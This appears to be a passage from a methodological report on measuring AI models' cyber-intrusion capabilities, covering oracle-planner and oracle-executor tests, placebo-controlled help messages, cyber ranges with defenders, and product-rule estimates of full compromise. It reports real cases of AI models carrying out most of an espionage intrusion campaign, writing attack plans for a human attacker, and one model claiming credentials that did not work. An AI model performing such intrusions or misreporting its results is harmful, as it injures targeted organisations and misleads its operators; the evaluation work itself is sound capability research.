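| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 6.5% (GPT-4o mini) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.5% | 5.5% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0% | 0.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5% | 3.0% (Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B) |

The system usually solved fewer challenges with the weaker executor, so execution mattered. Udeshi and colleagues did not try a weaker planner with the stronger executor, or the weaker model in both roles. Their results therefore cannot show whether planning mattered more than execution, or how much a better executor would help a weak planner.

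*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied both the planner and the executor on 84 office tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system completed about 30% of tasks, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and 2.0 Flash as executor, it completed about 50%. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner hurts performance more than a weak executor does. This may not hold for intrusions, where a single step can be much harder to carry out than a payment. It is also unclear how much the better executor could have helped, because the weak planner's poor plans could have hidden its skill.

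A model that is stronger overall may not be stronger in a particular role. In a separate experiment that allowed more rounds, Dong and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and compared two executors. The system completed 67.6% of tasks with 2.5 Flash and 54.8% with the larger 2.5 Pro. An evaluator who assumed that 2.5 Pro was the better executor would have concluded that better execution lowers the completion rate.

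Even a good replacement makes mistakes, so the result measures the difference between two models, not the distance from perfect planning or execution. The roles also overlap. A D-CIPHER executor, for example, chooses its own commands over up to 100 rounds per task, so it still has a lot to plan. A strong executor, like a skilled human tester, may make up for a vague plan.

The swap also requires a scaffold that separates the roles. *Cochise* (2026) describes one for penetration testing, in which the planner keeps the long-term record and a new executor handles each task. The separation lowers costs, but an agent without it also successfully attacked GOAD. If the tested model normally works as a single agent, the evaluator should first measure how much the separation alone changes its score.

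The order problem also remains. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) compares an existing penetration-testing agent with a version that adds a specially trained strategy model, and then with one that also adds a model for predicting the next step. It does not test a version with only the next-step model, so it cannot show what that model would add to the original agent. Testing all four combinations of a weaker and a stronger model as planner and executor would avoid this problem without requiring an expert plan or a library of tested actions. If the stronger planner helps much more than the stronger executor, the evaluator has a reason to build the oracle planner first.

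## Testing supplied help against a placebo message

Suppose an agent has an account on WEB-7 and keeps repeating the same failed search there. The evaluator sends a message pointing out that accounts from one server may work on another, and the agent then opens the customer database. The agent may have succeeded because of the information, but the message also interrupted it, and any interruption might have led it to drop the search and reconsider. A better score after help does not show which of these happened.

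Even a message with no useful content can change what an agent does. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, gave agents a choice of three actions after a message from another agent. On tasks that agents already had a permitted way to finish, they broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with a neutral message in the same format and 1.0% with no message. The neutral message alone raised the rate by four points, so comparing the real message only with no message would have overstated the effect of its content.

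The effect of an empty message is also hard to predict. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on a text game set in a household. They replaced the reasoning guidance in the prompt's worked examples with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task. GPT-4 succeeded more often with the phrase than with the real guidance (36.6% against 23.3%), while Claude Opus succeeded much less often (30% against 56.6%). Both models are long out of date, but these opposite results are a good reason to measure the effect for each model.

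### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first names the suspected obstacle and the milestone it blocks. In the example, the agent may not realise that the account could work elsewhere, and the blocked milestone is a login to DB-2. The help should remove only this obstacle. If the evaluator also named DB-2, the agent would receive a reconnaissance finding as well, and the evaluator could not tell which piece of information had mattered.

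The placebo has to match the help in length and form. It should be true and should not hint at the solution or suggest a new task.

| Condition | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| Help | Accounts from one server may work on another. |
| Placebo | Every server on this network uses local time. |
| Baseline | None |

The help and placebo messages both have eight words and 45 characters, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of the information. Comparing each with a baseline that has no message shows whether the placebo itself changes behaviour and how much the help would benefit an agent.

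Each environment should appear once in every condition, with the same model, scaffold and limits. Some copies of a range are easier than others, and this pairing prevents one condition from getting more of the easy ones. Even with pairing, the model's randomness can make two runs diverge before the message arrives. Zhu avoided this by freezing everything up to the message, so all conditions continued from the same point. An evaluator can do this in a range by saving the machines and the agent's conversation just before the message and restarting each condition from that saved state.

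Before the main runs, the evaluator commits to the messages, when to deliver them, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for excluding broken runs. The primary outcome should be reaching the blocked milestone, since later steps can fail for other reasons. Without these commitments, an evaluator who sees no effect on the milestone could switch to another measure that happens to favour the help.

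### An intervention that came too late

In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (August 2026), Shao and colleagues compared supplied help with a placebo message on their task, which requires a model to observe a generated value and reuse it later. Their first help message supplied the exact value at the stage where Gemini 2.5 Flash had to reuse it.

Shao and colleagues tried this on five pairs of runs. Both runs got far enough to receive a message in only two pairs, and all four of those runs finished the task, whether they received help or the placebo. The trial therefore gave almost no information about whether restoring the value helps. It did confirm that many runs were failing before reaching that point, so the team moved the intervention towards the start of the task.

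Judging from the transcripts, the obstacle seemed to be the repeated login attempts described earlier, which used SSH, a protocol for remote access, instead of HTTP, which the web services used. The new help explained which services used which protocol. It did not reveal the value, the file that held it, any credentials or the later steps. The placebo had the same number of bytes and lines but no information relevant to the task. Both messages arrived after the agent's second completed command, whether or not the run was going well.

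In the main study, the agent observed the value less often with the placebo than with no message. Across 85 environments with valid runs in both conditions, it observed the value in 62 baseline runs (72.9%) and 55 placebo runs (64.7%). An earlier trial on five environments had the opposite order, with the agent observing the value in all five runs with help, four with the placebo and two with no message. That trial alone might suggest that any message helps. Shao and colleagues used it only to settle the design and plan the sample size, and they kept its results out of the main analysis.

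### Counting the pairs that disagree

The main study used 92 new environments with three runs in each. Five placebo runs broke down because of the test equipment, which left 87 complete pairs of help and placebo runs. Shao and colleagues later repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same environments, messages and order of runs, and obtained 91 complete pairs. The counts below are calculated from their published totals.

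| Which runs observed the value | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 71 |
| Only the run with help | 29 | 1 |
| Only the run with the placebo | 3 | 19 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Total pairs | 87 | 91 |
| Rate with help | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Rate with placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |

Shao and colleagues used the exact McNemar test to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. The test ignores pairs in which both runs had the same result, since they favour neither message. If the content of the message made no difference, each of the remaining pairs, called discordant pairs, would be equally likely to favour the help or the placebo.

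Gemini 2.5 Flash had 32 discordant pairs, which split 29 to 3 in favour of the help. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + C(32,2) + C(32,3)] / 2³² = 0.0000026,

where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 32. That is about one in 390,000. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the 20 discordant pairs split 1 to 19, and the same calculation gives 0.00004, or about one in 25,000. Chance is a poor explanation for either result.

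The evaluator should report the difference in rates as well as the p-value, because a tiny p-value does not mean the effect is large. Here the difference is a gain of 29.9 percentage points for the older model and a loss of 19.8 percentage points for the newer one.

A small study can establish little with this test, which needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Five discordant pairs that all favour the help give a p-value of 0.0625. Agreeing pairs do not count towards the six, and the late intervention had no discordant pairs.

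All five missing runs in the first study came from the placebo condition, which could have biased the result. The original plan required a run to reach the point of intervention but did not cover runs that the equipment then cut short. Before looking at the outcomes, Shao and colleagues decided to exclude these runs. They then checked both extremes, and the split would still be 29 to 3 if the value had been observed in all five runs, or 34 to 3 if it had been observed in none. For the newer model, they wrote the exclusion rule into the plan beforehand.

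Compared with no message, the help raised the older model's rate from 72.2% to 95.6% over 90 pairs, a gain of 23 points rather than the 30 measured against the placebo. The placebo may have distracted the agent somewhat, which would account for part of the 30-point gap. The help was beneficial in both comparisons, but 23 points is the better estimate of what it adds for an agent that would otherwise get no message.

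### Why the diagnosis did not carry over

Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 97.6% of the runs in which it observed the value, so removing the early obstacle was almost enough for it to complete the task. Help therefore raised both its milestone rate and its final success rate, the latter from 64.4% with the placebo to 94.3%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely had that obstacle. It missed the value in only one of 91 runs with the placebo, so correct information about protocols could hardly improve its rate. The published totals imply that it also observed the value in about 86 of 90 runs with no message, well above its rate with help, so the harm does not depend on the choice of placebo.

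The newer model finished only 36.1% of the runs in which it had observed the value. Most of its failures came after that observation, so a message about protocols could not address them. Its final success rate was 30.8% with help and 44.0% with the placebo. Of the 40 discordant pairs, 14 succeeded only with help and 26 only with the placebo, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08).

Shao and colleagues do not identify the cause of the later failures or of the reversal. The scaffold is one possible cause, because they kept the first study's settings, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, and these may suit the newer model less well. Repeating some runs with a higher limit would test this.

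An evaluator who assumed that the older model's diagnosis still applied would have lowered the newer model's score by supplying help for a problem it had mostly overcome. The milestone counts need to come first for every new model, because they take less work than a paired study and show whether an obstacle still stops enough runs to be worth testing.

The message's effect in Zhu's tests also depended on what the agent needed. When agents already had a safe way to finish, the real message increased violations by 16.4 points over the placebo. When they lacked information they needed to finish safely, supplying it raised safe completion by 74.2 points over no message. These were artificial tasks with one decision each, and Zhu designed the two kinds to have opposite needs, so the effect sizes do not carry over to intrusions.

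### Placebos for a whole plan

A placebo for a complete attack plan is harder to write than one for a single sentence. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents handwritten plans for customer-service tasks. Their control was words from the company's policy in random order, with the same word count and surrounding labels as the plans.

Across 265 pairs, the success rate was 7.2 points higher with the real plans than with the scrambled text (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The rate was 1.9 points higher with the scrambled text than with no plan, a difference compatible with no effect. The real plans' advantage over the scrambled text varied widely between models. Qwen and Kimi both succeeded in roughly one task in ten without a plan, but Qwen scored 13.3 points higher with the real plans than with the scrambled text, while Kimi scored 1.4 points lower. None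 of these single-model differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. The real plans raised the success rate of all four models in the main analysis, including Kimi, by 5.8 to 11.6 points compared with no plan.

An agent can probably recognise scrambled text as useless and ignore it, but it has to attend to a real plan. Zhang, Xu and Chen acknowledge that their control does not match a plan's readability or structure. Part of the 7.2 points could therefore come from having any coherent list of steps.

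Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, used coherent text instead. Models attempted data-analysis tasks with a guide to the work, a guide to setting up office supplies that was within 1% of its length, or no guide. They passed 67.5%, 66.9% and 68.3% respectively. The data-analysis guides, which another model had written, had no measurable benefit. Huang warns that the office-supply control may not be harmless, because unrelated instructions can still affect a model.

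For an intrusion test, a coherent placebo could be a plan of similar length for documenting the network, with a note that it is optional background. It should contain no host names or facts that are missing from the original task. Since an agent might still waste steps following it, the evaluator can add a scrambled version and a condition with no plan. If the real plan beats all three, its content is the likely reason. If it beats only the documentation plan, that placebo may have hurt the agent's performance.

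### Scores with help are not upper limits

A model given correct information can do worse than it does without it, so the oracle-planner score is not necessarily a ceiling on end-to-end success. At the first important milestone, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 79.1% with the oracle planner, about 16 points lower than with no message.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives another example, using ordinary database questions. The researchers read logs of failed runs and advised models to inspect the database's structure first. They also gave a confusing column a clearer name. The average score on questions about one fact rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30.

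For questions about six facts, the researchers made the same changes and added that zero could be a correct answer. The success rate of one strong model, an updated version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, fell from 71.7% to 56.2% on one set of hardware and also fell in two other set-ups. The original version's rate rose from 45.8% to 55.0%. With the hints, the updated model capitalised database values incorrectly more often. It also stopped checking its assumptions against samples of the data, but it had done so in only 3% of runs before, so the capitalisation errors probably explain more of the drop. The changes affected the database as well as the instructions, so this is weaker evidence about messages than the paired study.

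Correct help can also make an agent run out of steps. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), coding agents generally followed instruction files about the software they were editing. The files led them to test and explore more and take more steps, but did not significantly change how often they succeeded. An intrusion agent near its step limit could fail because it used steps on sensible but unnecessary checks in the plan.

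An unchanged score can also result from opposing effects. Liu and colleagues found that a network map by itself did not improve average best-of-three success on company networks, while adding hints about vulnerabilities raised it by 13.4 points. The map may have been useless, or the longer prompt may have hurt performance as much as the map helped. A placebo map of the same size, showing only what the agents already knew, would help distinguish these explanations.

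Harmful help also distorts the division of the end-to-end gap. If a model succeeds in 60% of runs alone and 50% with a correct plan, supplying the plan first gives planning a contribution of minus 10 points. That number reflects how the model responded to the plan and is weak evidence about the quality of its own planning. The evaluator should check whether the plan is too long, is supplied at a bad time or prevents useful exploration.

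An evaluator should therefore report an oracle-planner score as the model's performance with one particular plan, next to its score without one. Using the oracle-planner score as an upper limit for full compromise requires the transport assumption and evidence that the help does no harm. If several wordings are available, the evaluator can try each and rerun the best on new environments. Without the rerun, the highest score will tend to be too high, because the results are noisy and the top wording may have scored well partly by luck.

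## How closely supplied plans and execution resemble real operations

A test that supplies the plan or the execution relies on an assumption about how attackers divide the work with an AI. An oracle-planner test resembles an attack in which an expert decides what to do and an AI does the hands-on work. An oracle-executor test resembles one in which an AI advises a capable person who can carry out whatever it suggests. If real attackers divide the work differently, both tests can still help diagnose a model's weaknesses, but their scores are weaker evidence about the threat.

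### An expert directing an AI

The best-known case of people directing an AI attack is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

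People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final selection of data to take. Claude did most of the work between these decisions, including finding weaknesses, writing attacks and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

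The share of the work a person did is a poor measure of how much of the planning they did, because choosing a target takes far less effort than scanning it. A person could do 10% of the work and still make most of the important decisions. But in this campaign, Claude found the internal services itself and worked out which credentials opened which systems. The operators seem to have supplied little more than an objective and a few approvals. The test closest to this campaign is therefore an end-to-end test that pauses for approval at three points, because an oracle-planner test gives the model much more help than the operators seem to have given.

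Anthropic's account is ambiguous about who planned the rest of the attack. In one passage, Claude divides a complex attack into tasks for other copies of Claude. In another, Claude is an execution engine inside a larger system, whose logic tracks the attack and moves it from one phase to the next. If the operators wrote that logic, their software supplied part of the plan. In that case, the copies of Claude that received narrow tasks without the wider context were in much the same position as a model given a plan one step at a time.

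Outside experts dispute how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes it as "a hybrid model" under human direction and suggests that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Anthropic's evidence for autonomy includes a peak rate of several operations per second. That is too fast for a person but not for an ordinary script, so it does not show that Claude chose the steps. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that critics also faulted Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise (technical traces that help others recognise an attack). Without them, outsiders can verify very little of the account.

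Claude also claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. In an oracle-planner test with an automatic check after each step, the evaluator does this checking, so the score applies to an operator who catches every false claim. To represent a less careful operator, the evaluator could move on whenever the model reports success, then count the runs that continued after a failed step.

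Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Russian espionage group's approach is closer to an oracle planner. Its operators mainly revised, as needed, the written instructions that Claude Code followed in the group's automated workflows. These instructions were reusable and less specific than a plan for one network. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each arrangement is.

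### An AI advising a person

RAND, a US research organisation, tested the advisory arrangement in a randomised trial for AISI, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

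Almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates of AI's benefit were not statistically significant, so the difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

An oracle-executor test of the same models might have produced much higher scores. A person who follows a chatbot's advice has to understand it, act on it and describe the result, and can make mistakes at each step. The models also refused to answer some questions for half of the people who had AI access, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore cannot show whether people failed the harder chains because the advice was poor or because they couldn't use it. Having a skilled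 tester use the same models on the same chains would help separate these causes.

The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them get started by giving them basic skills, motivation or both. A reliable executor needs neither, so an oracle-executor test does not measure the kind of help that seems to have mattered most to novices.

By April 2026, an AI agent could carry out the steps itself instead of advising a person. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the operator mainly dealt with processes that got stuck.

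The later study changed both the models and who executed the steps, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the human executor. Testing the 2025 models as agents, and having people use the 2026 models as chatbots, would help separate the two effects. The researchers also saw one model save time by using progress another model had left on a target. Rebuilding the targets between runs would prevent this.

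In a criminal campaign in early 2026, AI models wrote step-by-step attack plans and a human attacker with limited skill carried them out. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewall devices through exposed login pages and weak passwords. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to go further. AWS found the models' commands technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan and could not debug a failed attack.

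Some of those failures came from the plans. The attacker's notes record targets that the owners had already patched and vulnerabilities that did not apply to the installed software. A perfect executor would also have failed at those steps, but it would have reported the result accurately and given the model a chance to revise the plan.

A human executor's skill can also change during the work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that less expert competitors tended to repeat prompts in the hope of a better answer, but that some beginners learned enough from the AI to solve challenges they could not have solved otherwise.

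The advisory arrangement, in which AI only answers a person's questions, may now be less relevant to serious attacks. In most of the operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that AI executed or coordinated the attack directly.

### What the interfaces leave out

The table compares each test score with what the same attacker and model would probably achieve in a real operation.

| What the test leaves out | Effect on an oracle-planner score | Effect on an oracle-executor score |
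|---|---|---|
| Planning without hindsight | Raises it | Raises it if the builders chose the actions to suit this range |
| Uncertain observations | Raises it if a check confirms each step | Raises it |
| Failed tools | Little effect if the model runs its own tools | Raises it |
| Time pressure | Raises it, unless the test has a tighter limit | Same |
| Defenders who respond | Raises it | Raises it |
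| Plans that must change midway | Raises it if the plan always works; lowers it if a real expert would have revised a failing plan | Little effect if the model can revise its own plan |

Zero Energy, the AISI range with no planted route, shows how much a supplied plan can depend on hindsight. Help Net Security reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them. A plan based on a successful run would leave out the experiments that didn't help, but an expert planning the attack beforehand could not have known which those were.

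Even a small amount of false information can change which system scores best. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested programs that defend a simulated network, first with accurate observations and then with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. All scored significantly lower with the errors. One version designed for noisy data had the lowest average score without errors but the highest with them. The size of the effect may not carry over to attackers, but an evaluator who gives planners only perfect observations could likewise rank them wrongly.

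A test's time limit can make a model's score too high or too low to reflect how it would do in a real operation. A real attacker may have to finish before anyone notices, and most tests don't include that deadline, which can raise scores. But a test can also allow too little time. The GTG-1002 campaign included sessions over several days, while researchers have limited attempts on MHBench networks to 60 or 75 minutes. A model that needs longer will do worse in the test than it would in such a campaign.

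Active defenders are probably the most important omission. AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy later added automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

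*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders. On two MHBench networks, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, a defender slowed the attack by a factor of three and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. The defenders also fixed weaknesses during the attack, so these results combine the effects of detecting the attacker and making the targets harder to attack.

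The quality of the defender matters too. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers' employers include companies that sell security AI and cyber ranges, so independent tests would be useful.

In *PocketAgents* (2026), AI defenders contained an emulated attack on the first machine in 13 of 18 trials. The attack always used the same control server, so a defender could stop it by blocking one address. An attacker able to change the plan might have switched to another server, which a test with a fixed plan would not capture.

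Some omissions make an attack harder in a test than in reality. A range usually has one target, whereas the attacker in the AWS case abandoned well-protected organisations for easier ones. An attacker with a 10% chance against each of 30 organisations would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of at least one success, if the results were independent. Zero Energy also lacked real users and old, neglected systems, which give attackers more ways in. AISI did not measure how much a person steering the agent would help.

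Both oracle tests can also miss help that AI provides before an intrusion. AISI's ranges begin once the attacker has network access, but Anthropic found in a separate analysis that preparing for an attack was the most common AI-enabled activity.

### Adding realism in measured steps

An evaluator can begin with the clean version of a test and add complications one at a time, keeping the model, range and limits the same.

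In a conditional plan, the next step depends on what the model observes. For example, the model might have to read the customer table if the account has rights on DB-2, and otherwise look for another account on WEB-7. The evaluator prepares one version of the range for each branch and uses them equally often. If the wrong branch leads nowhere, a model that always picks the same branch can succeed in at most half the runs. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* contains larger tests of this kind, based on real incidents, and scores the model's choice of branch.

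The evaluator can also include one known error in the plan, such as naming DB-2 when the records are on DB-3. Suppose a model finishes 80 of 100 runs with the correct plan and 50 of 100 with the error. The error reduced its success rate by 30 percentage points, and the evaluator can check the logs to see whether the model failed to notice the mistake or noticed it but couldn't find DB-3. Other versions of the plan can omit a step or include one that no longer works. The AWS case suggests a realistic error, relying on a vulnerability that the target's owner has already patched.

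The evaluator can also give the planner partial information, for example by having the executor report only ten of the company's twelve servers, as if two had not answered the scan. A good planner may ask for a second scan, while a weak one may treat the list as complete. The evaluator should withhold one fact at a time to learn which omission matters.

In an oracle-executor test, the evaluator can also set how often actions fail. Suppose a plan needs ten steps that each work 95% of the time, failures are independent and the model cannot retry. Even a perfect planner will then succeed in only about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). If the model can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate rises to about 97.5%.

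This difference can measure how well a model recovers. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of runs when the executor never fails. With the less reliable executor, it should succeed in about 48% if it never retries and about 78% if it always retries once. A score of 55% would suggest that the model usually gives up after a failure.

The type of failure matters as well as the rate. A model can retry after a temporary fault but must find another route around a permanent one. A silent failure, where the executor reports success although nothing happened, also tests whether the model checks its results. The evaluator should decide beforehand which attempts will fail, for example the first login to DB-2, so that every model faces the same failures.

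Defenders are harder to reproduce exactly from run to run than other additions to a test. An evaluator can start with a fixed response, such as changing the DB-2 password ten minutes after the agent enters WEB-7, and add an AI or human defender later. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing with active defenders but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defender's skill.

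### Isolated skills or realistic attacks

Each complication that makes a test more realistic also makes failures harder to explain. After a silent failure, for example, a model might go wrong because it misread the output, planned badly or did not know how to recover. A realistic enough test therefore mixes the causes that an oracle test is meant to separate.

Irregular argues for realistic scenarios because models often do well on separate tasks but fail to combine the skills involved. This suggests that scores on separate tasks overestimate what a model can do in a real attack, although Irregular concludes that such tests underestimate the risk. Realistic tests are still necessary because testing skills in isolation cannot reveal a failure to combine them. Irregular acknowledges that even its own scenarios remain artificial.

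Clean tests are better for comparing models over time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in AI defenders improving along with AI attackers, because this keeps the range difficult. But if both sides improve equally, an attacker's score could stay the same even though the attacker has become much more dangerous to a network with an older defence. An evaluator would need to keep one defender unchanged to detect the improvement.

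The choice also depends on who will use the result. A developer who wants to know whether a model plans badly needs a test without raw output or broken tools, which would obscure the answer. A government that wants to know what novices could achieve with a chatbot should test real novices, because a perfect executor would not make the mistakes they might make in following the chatbot's advice.

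## Estimating full compromise from isolated scores

An evaluator with a separate score for each step of an attack can try to combine the scores into an estimate of end-to-end success. The estimate would be most useful where complete successes are too rare to count. If a model takes over a network once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator would need about 10,000 full runs to see one success, but far fewer runs to learn how often the model passes each step.

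### The product rule

The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply them. If an attack has five steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it can retry each failed step once without losing its earlier progress, its chance of completing each step rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²), and its chance of completing the whole attack rises to about 82% (0.96⁵). The evaluator therefore needs to know both the step scores and how often a real attacker could retry.

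Small errors in the step scores become large errors in the estimated completion rate for a long attack. With 32 steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its runs. At 95% per step it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Ten runs of a step are too few to distinguish these rates, because a model with a true rate of 90% would complete all ten about a third of the time.

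For a fixed sequence of necessary steps, the following formula is always true:

P(full success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, after step 1) × … × P(last step, after all the others).

To estimate the chance of full compromise by multiplying the success rates of each step, each rate should come from runs in which the agent reached that step by itself. An isolated test measures the success rate from a state that the evaluator prepared. Multiplying isolated scores is valid only if the two rates are equal, every step is necessary and the order is fixed.

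### How the rule goes wrong

If two steps each succeed half the time and are independent, both succeed in 25% of runs. But both might depend on whether the model recalls how one piece of software works, so that they always succeed or fail together. The joint rate is then 50%. Isolated tests can't distinguish these cases, because each step scores 50% either way.

The same problem affects scores for planning and execution. In the invented example used earlier to divide the gap, the model succeeded in 40% of runs when execution was supplied and 50% when the plan was supplied. The product of these rates, 20%, matched the model's end-to-end rate because planning and execution faults occurred independently. The end-to-end rate would have been 40% if the two kinds of fault had coincided as often as possible, and zero if they had coincided as rarely as possible.

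Multiplying the scores for each step also fails when there are alternative routes. According to Help Net Security, the misconfiguration in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the external machines. An evaluator who had made those external machines a required milestone would have multiplied by the score for a step the models could skip.

Estimates also go wrong because isolated tests leave out the agent's own earlier mistakes. A prepared starting state is usually clean, but an agent that gets there by itself may have locked an account, noted a wrong password or used most of its budget. The agent's decisions may also get worse as its context fills up, which Irregular tracks in its scenarios.

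The table applies each problem to the five-step attack, for which the product rule always predicts 33%.

| What happens in full runs | Actual success rate |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| One shared cause decides all five steps | 80% |
| A second, independent route is equally difficult | 55% |
| Earlier mistakes lower each step after the first to 60% | 10% |

The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and an evaluator cannot assume it is cautious. Multiplying the PentestEval stage scores, for instance, gave about 2% for a pipeline that succeeded in 31% of runs.

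### Milestones and expert help

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind based an evaluation procedure on the product rule. They first ran the agent on the task end to end. If it never succeeded, they used the milestone method: they divided the task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates. They took the starting states from a human-written solution.

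If the agent also failed at a milestone, the researchers used expert best-of-N. Each time the agent had to act, they sampled several possible messages from the model and sorted them from most to least probable. An expert then chose the first message that seemed to make progress. Choosing the i-th message counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which converts to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first message counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. The estimate is the product of these probabilities over all the messages in the run.

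This formula lowers the estimate even for an agent that needs no help. If the first message is always good, the true chance of progress may be close to 100%, but the formula still halves the estimate at each step, so ten trivial steps reduce it to 0.1%.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten tasks whose true success rate they could also measure. None involved hacking. The tasks required an agent to use a terminal, run Python code or solve logic and mathematics problems, and each was divided into two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. Both models are long out of date, so the study is now useful for comparing the methods, not for assessing the models.

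The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task with 16 possible messages at each step. The table shows six of the ten tasks, but the averages are calculated from the published results for all ten.

| Task | Observed success, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
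| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Write a script and reuse its output | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Work out who gave no present | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Modify a script, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58.2% | 44.4% | 3.0% |

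Both methods underestimated the observed rate on all ten tasks. The expert method was much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. The agent nearly always completed the doubling task, but that task has eight milestones, and halving the estimate eight times gives 0.4%, the figure in the table.

The milestone method was accurate when Højmark and colleagues enforced its assumptions by regrading the same runs, counting a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order. The average success rate was then 46.1%, close to the estimate of 44.4%. Only one task fell outside its 97.5% interval, compared with seven when only the final answer counted. On the gas task, the agent followed the prescribed route in 58 of 100 runs but reached the right answer in 91.

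A longer account of the work, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, explains how agents succeeded outside the prescribed route. Some solved a problem in units that the researchers had not expected, and some guessed the output of a program without running it. Others solved a milestone but did not submit the result. An intrusion test can check milestones automatically, so that agents don't need to submit results. But a network often has several routes to the same machine, so the error from agents leaving the prescribed route is likely to remain.

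The researchers proposed replacing expert best-of-N with a method in which the expert counts how many of ten sampled messages make progress and continues from the best one. The share of useful messages serves as the success rate for that step. The method's estimates average about 41% across the ten tasks, far closer to the truth than 3%. However, it treats an unhelpful message as a permanent failure, although a capable agent may correct itself at the next step. The researchers concluded that only end-to-end runs were reliable enough for critical decisions.

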